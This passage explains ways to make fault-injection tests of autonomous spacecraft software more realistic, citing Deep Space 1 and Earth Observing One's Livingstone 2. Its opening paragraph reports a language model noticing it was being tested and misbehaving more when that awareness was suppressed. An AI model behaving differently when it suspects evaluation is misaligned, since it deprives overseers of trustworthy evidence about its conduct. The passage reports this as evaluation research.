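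Some language models state that they seem to be in a test. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reported that the model did this during some of its safety evaluations. When researchers suppressed internal activity associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often in some of the tests. Good behavior in a test is weaker evidence about such a system, because it may be partly a response to signs of the test. Neither spacecraft carried software of this kind.

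### Making injected faults more realistic

The most direct improvement is to start the fault nearer the hardware, by blocking commands to a working device or altering raw sensor data before the monitors process them. The false data should also have the noise and delays of real data, which engineers can achieve by recording normal readings from the spacecraft and adding the fault to the recording. They can also vary the assumptions they are least sure of. Before the Braille flyby, for example, the team could have made Spoof 10 times fainter in one rehearsal and 60 times fainter in another. That would have shown how AutoNav behaved when it could not find its target, though it might not have revealed the detector's weakness.

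Records of past failures are a good source of faults that designers would not invent. The ion engine failure on Deep Space 1 in 1998 would make a useful scenario for later spacecraft, because the engine shut down, did not restart despite repeated commands, and then recovered. But these records are biased toward faults that spacecraft survived. A lost spacecraft may leave almost no telemetry, as with the Mars Polar Lander, so the most serious failures may be the hardest to reproduce.

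Someone other than the people who built the model should choose at least some of the faults. Engineers who had operated Earth Observing One for years supplied the knowledge for the model. A second group with similar experience could have picked failures without seeing the list of fault modes. The testers could then have counted how often the software identified the right part, reported an unknown fault in it, identified the wrong part, or detected nothing. These failures would have tested the "unknown" mode much more severely than scenarios based on the model.

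Testing faults in combination is also practical, at least two at a time. Fifteen fault modes form 105 pairs, a few of them impossible, such as a cover stuck both open and closed. Running every pair would take roughly 13 days of continuous testing at about three hours per scenario, the usual time on the Earth Observing One testbed. The 455 combinations of three would take about eight weeks. Testers could select those in which one failure might cause another, and add conditions such as an overloaded processor or late telemetry.

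Announcing a fault in advance doesn't affect software like the Remote Agent, but it can greatly affect operators. Injecting faults secretly, as the ADAPT testbed's "Antagonist" does, would therefore make tests more realistic for them.

Long passive runs could also make the timing more realistic for the software. Livingstone 2 monitored about 2,100 ordinary imaging sequences, and its team could have injected faults into a few at random. If the team had altered only the copy of the telemetry sent to Livingstone 2, the satellite could have kept taking pictures normally. The faults would then have occurred under the same processor loads and message delays that caused problems in routine use. If a real fault had also occurred during the run, engineers could have compared its readings with those they had invented for the injected faults.
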